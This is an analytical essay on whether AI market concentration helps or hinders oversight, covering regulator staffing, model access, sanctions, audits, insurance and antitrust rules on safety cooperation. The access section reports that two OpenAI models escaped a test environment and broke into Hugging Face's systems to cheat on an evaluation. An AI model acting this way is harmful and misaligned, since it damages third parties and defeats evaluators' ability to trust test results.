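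The provider tends to spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Suppose it charges subscriptions, gets half of the gain through bargaining, and has training data that transfers only partly to its customers' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale). As long as its customers also invest, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the industry's profit. A provider with more bargaining power gets more of the gain and invests more. This gives some support to the case for a powerful developer, although bargaining power and market share differ.

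Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether one developer would be safer than four. It also assumes identical businesses and leaves out catastrophic risk, the main concern of the frontier safety laws. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers investment, though a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market. But this result assumes perfect enforcement, which regulators are far from achieving.

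### What regulators have today

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, about 40 on AI safety | Can require it since August 2026 | Can fine developers and restrict or withdraw models |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Depends on developers' cooperation | No regulatory powers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Lost its head in July 2026 | No federal frontier AI law requires it | No federal frontier AI law to enforce |

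The EU has the strongest powers but was slow to build the staff to use them. In May 2024, the Commission said its whole AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The office had no head of AI safety until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety unit at 36 people, while the Commission told the European Parliament it had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office also has well over 100 responsibilities (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

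These problems have little to do with how many developers there are, except that competing developers bid up the pay of the people regulators need. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta recruited one Apple employee with a package worth more than $200 million. That is well above AISI's annual budget, although the package may cover several years. A single dominant developer would have less reason to pay that much, so concentration might make hiring slightly easier for governments.

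AISI has more technical staff than the EU's safety unit, and HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But AISI is a research organization. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that Britain set it up to monitor risks and chose not to regulate the development of frontier models. The paper proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI, but Britain still doesn't have one.

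The US center is in the Commerce Department, where all three leading bills in Congress would put a new regulator. The center's head, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins 2026). Federal incident reporting is at an early stage. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set it up only in October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin 2026).

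### Access to models

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release with the developers' permission. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring them was sensible, since few people elsewhere know how frontier models work. But if only two or three companies could offer officials their next job, those officials might hesitate to antagonize the companies.

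Governments sometimes depend on developers for resources too. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab will look for biological threats and isn't a regulator, but ministers may still find it awkward to restrict a company whose models the lab depends on.

The EU also relied on goodwill at first. Before the EU's powers took effect, Anthropic offered the bloc's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. The offer was welcome, but Anthropic didn't have to make it. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to require access, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

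The new powers may be weakest before a model's release. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear how the act applied to the breach, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

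No developer seems to have publicly refused any of these bodies access to a model, but an institute that relies on consent has a reason to keep quiet about a refusal, because it will want to see the same company's next model. The fewer developers there are, the more the institute depends on each one's goodwill. A legal right of access removes most of this problem, however many developers there are.

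### Sanctions, rivals and lobbying

Regulators can't easily withdraw a widely used model. If a model serves 10% of the market, its rivals need to expand by about 11% to absorb its customers. If it serves 60%, they need to expand by 150%, and they may not have enough chips to do so. ONC similarly can't realistically decertify Epic.

AI regulators can block a new version of a model while customers keep using the old one. Customers miss some improvements, but their work isn't interrupted. The power to stop a release is therefore more useful against a dominant developer than the power to withdraw a model later, although it doesn't help when the flaw is in the version people already use.

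Rivals can also help find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and few others have the skills and computing power to do this well. If there were only one developer, no rival could test its models, and officials would have nothing to compare its accident record with.

But customers' staff, not the large number of vendors, exposed the cheating in EHR certification. The EU now has channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on a model, and a separate one for whistleblowers. These should work even with few developers, provided people use them.

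Customers who can't leave their vendor look for faults less, because finding one does them little good. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a customer's ability to recover its losses from a harmful product is proportional to 1/(1 + s), where s is the cost of switching. When s rises from 1 to 9, that ability falls from a half to a tenth of what it would be if switching were free. Regulators then get less evidence from customers. Independent audits can help make up for this, and so can liability that depends on the harm itself rather than on regulators catching the vendor.

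Lobbying is harder to tie to concentration. A company with half the market gets about half the benefit of a favorable rule, so it has more reason to pay for lobbying than one with 1%. Yet EHR vendors lobbied effectively through their trade association even when there were many of them. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and groups that favor AI safety had become major funders, according to Hashim and Irwin. Money evidently doesn't guarantee a win when voters want regulation, though companies may have more influence over technical details that voters never hear about.

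### Outside evaluators and insurers

Governments could add capacity by relying on outside evaluators, but in a concentrated industry those evaluators would depend more on each client. An auditor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, compared with 2.5% for an auditor with 40. Six companies have agreed to hire safety auditors under the recent White House agreement. The auditing business could also become concentrated, because there are probably few organizations that can test a frontier model properly, although nobody seems to keep a reliable count.

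An auditor's terms of access to a model matter as much as who pays for the audit. Research cited by Burnat and Davidson finds that an auditor who can only send questions to a model and read the answers can't check its safety rigorously. The auditor also needs to see the model's inner workings, its training data and the developer's test records. A developer that negotiates the scope of an audit can withhold some of these, or insist on deciding what the auditor publishes. Public money, such as the more than £15 million AISI has for research grants, helps auditors stay independent but doesn't give them a right to see a model.

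Insurers have a different reason to check developers, because they pay when something goes wrong. They can charge risky developers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But an insured company has less reason to be careful, since someone else bears part of the loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

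Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents. If a developer with $20 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage, it can't lose more than the $20 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Ordinary insurance policies typically exclude such risks. Trout proposes that the government require developers to insure against them, ideally through one specialized insurer that the major developers own together. The rule would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

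Trout's response to concentration among AI developers is a monopoly insurer that the developers own. Competing insurers sometimes set prices too low to win customers and then neglect safety, much as AI developers might. Because the developers would pay for each other's accidents, they would have good reason to insist on inspections. But such a small group of owners could also agree on lenient standards for everyone. Four developers are too few to spread a catastrophic loss, and there is little data for setting premiums. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research. The proposal is best treated as an addition to government inspection.

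### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

Four developers can coordinate more easily than twelve, because there are only six pairs that might need an agreement instead of 66. An industry body can reduce the number of agreements needed, and the Frontier Model Forum already does some of this for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary arrangement for sharing information.

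American antitrust law may discourage deeper cooperation between AI companies. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, fix prices or divide markets, and it can apply when they exchange commercially sensitive information. Joint safety tests shouldn't raise much concern if the companies keep prices and product plans out of them. An agreement to pause development is riskier because it limits output, and companies could use it as an excuse to save money and keep selling old models.

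Fear of a lawsuit can stop developers from cooperating in useful ways, even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination were lawful. That same year, the federal agencies' 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors ceased to apply. Felstead recommends new guidance, or legislation modeled on laws that protect joint research and information sharing.

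Mergers would let developers coordinate without an agreement between competitors, but they are a poor way to get around antitrust law. A narrow exemption could cover joint tests and reports of accidents and near misses while keeping the companies as rivals. For a pause, a government order is better than a private agreement because it would apply to everyone, including developers outside the Forum, and wouldn't require the companies to agree with each other.

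### Market structure, law and funding

| Part of oversight | Effect of a more concentrated industry | Effect of law and funding |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and testing | Small help | Large |
| Expertise | Mixed: easier hiring, but fewer independent experts | Large |
| Access to models | Harder to get by consent | Decisive if the law requires access before release |
| Sanctions | Much harder to use on a model already in use | Moderate: a power to block releases helps |
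| Comparison and outside checks | Harm | Moderate: public funding and audit rights help |
| Safety coordination | Moderate help | Large: rules or an antitrust exemption can replace mergers |

These grades are judgments, but arithmetic supports the one for staff. The EU has 40 officials for a dozen developers, or about 3.3 per developer. If half the developers left the market, that would rise to 6.7. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would provide 13.3 officials per developer even if all twelve stayed.

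Market structure matters most for sanctions, because a larger regulatory budget doesn't provide customers with another supplier. Regulators facing a dominant developer would have to find most problems before release, while they could still block a product without cutting off anyone who already uses it.
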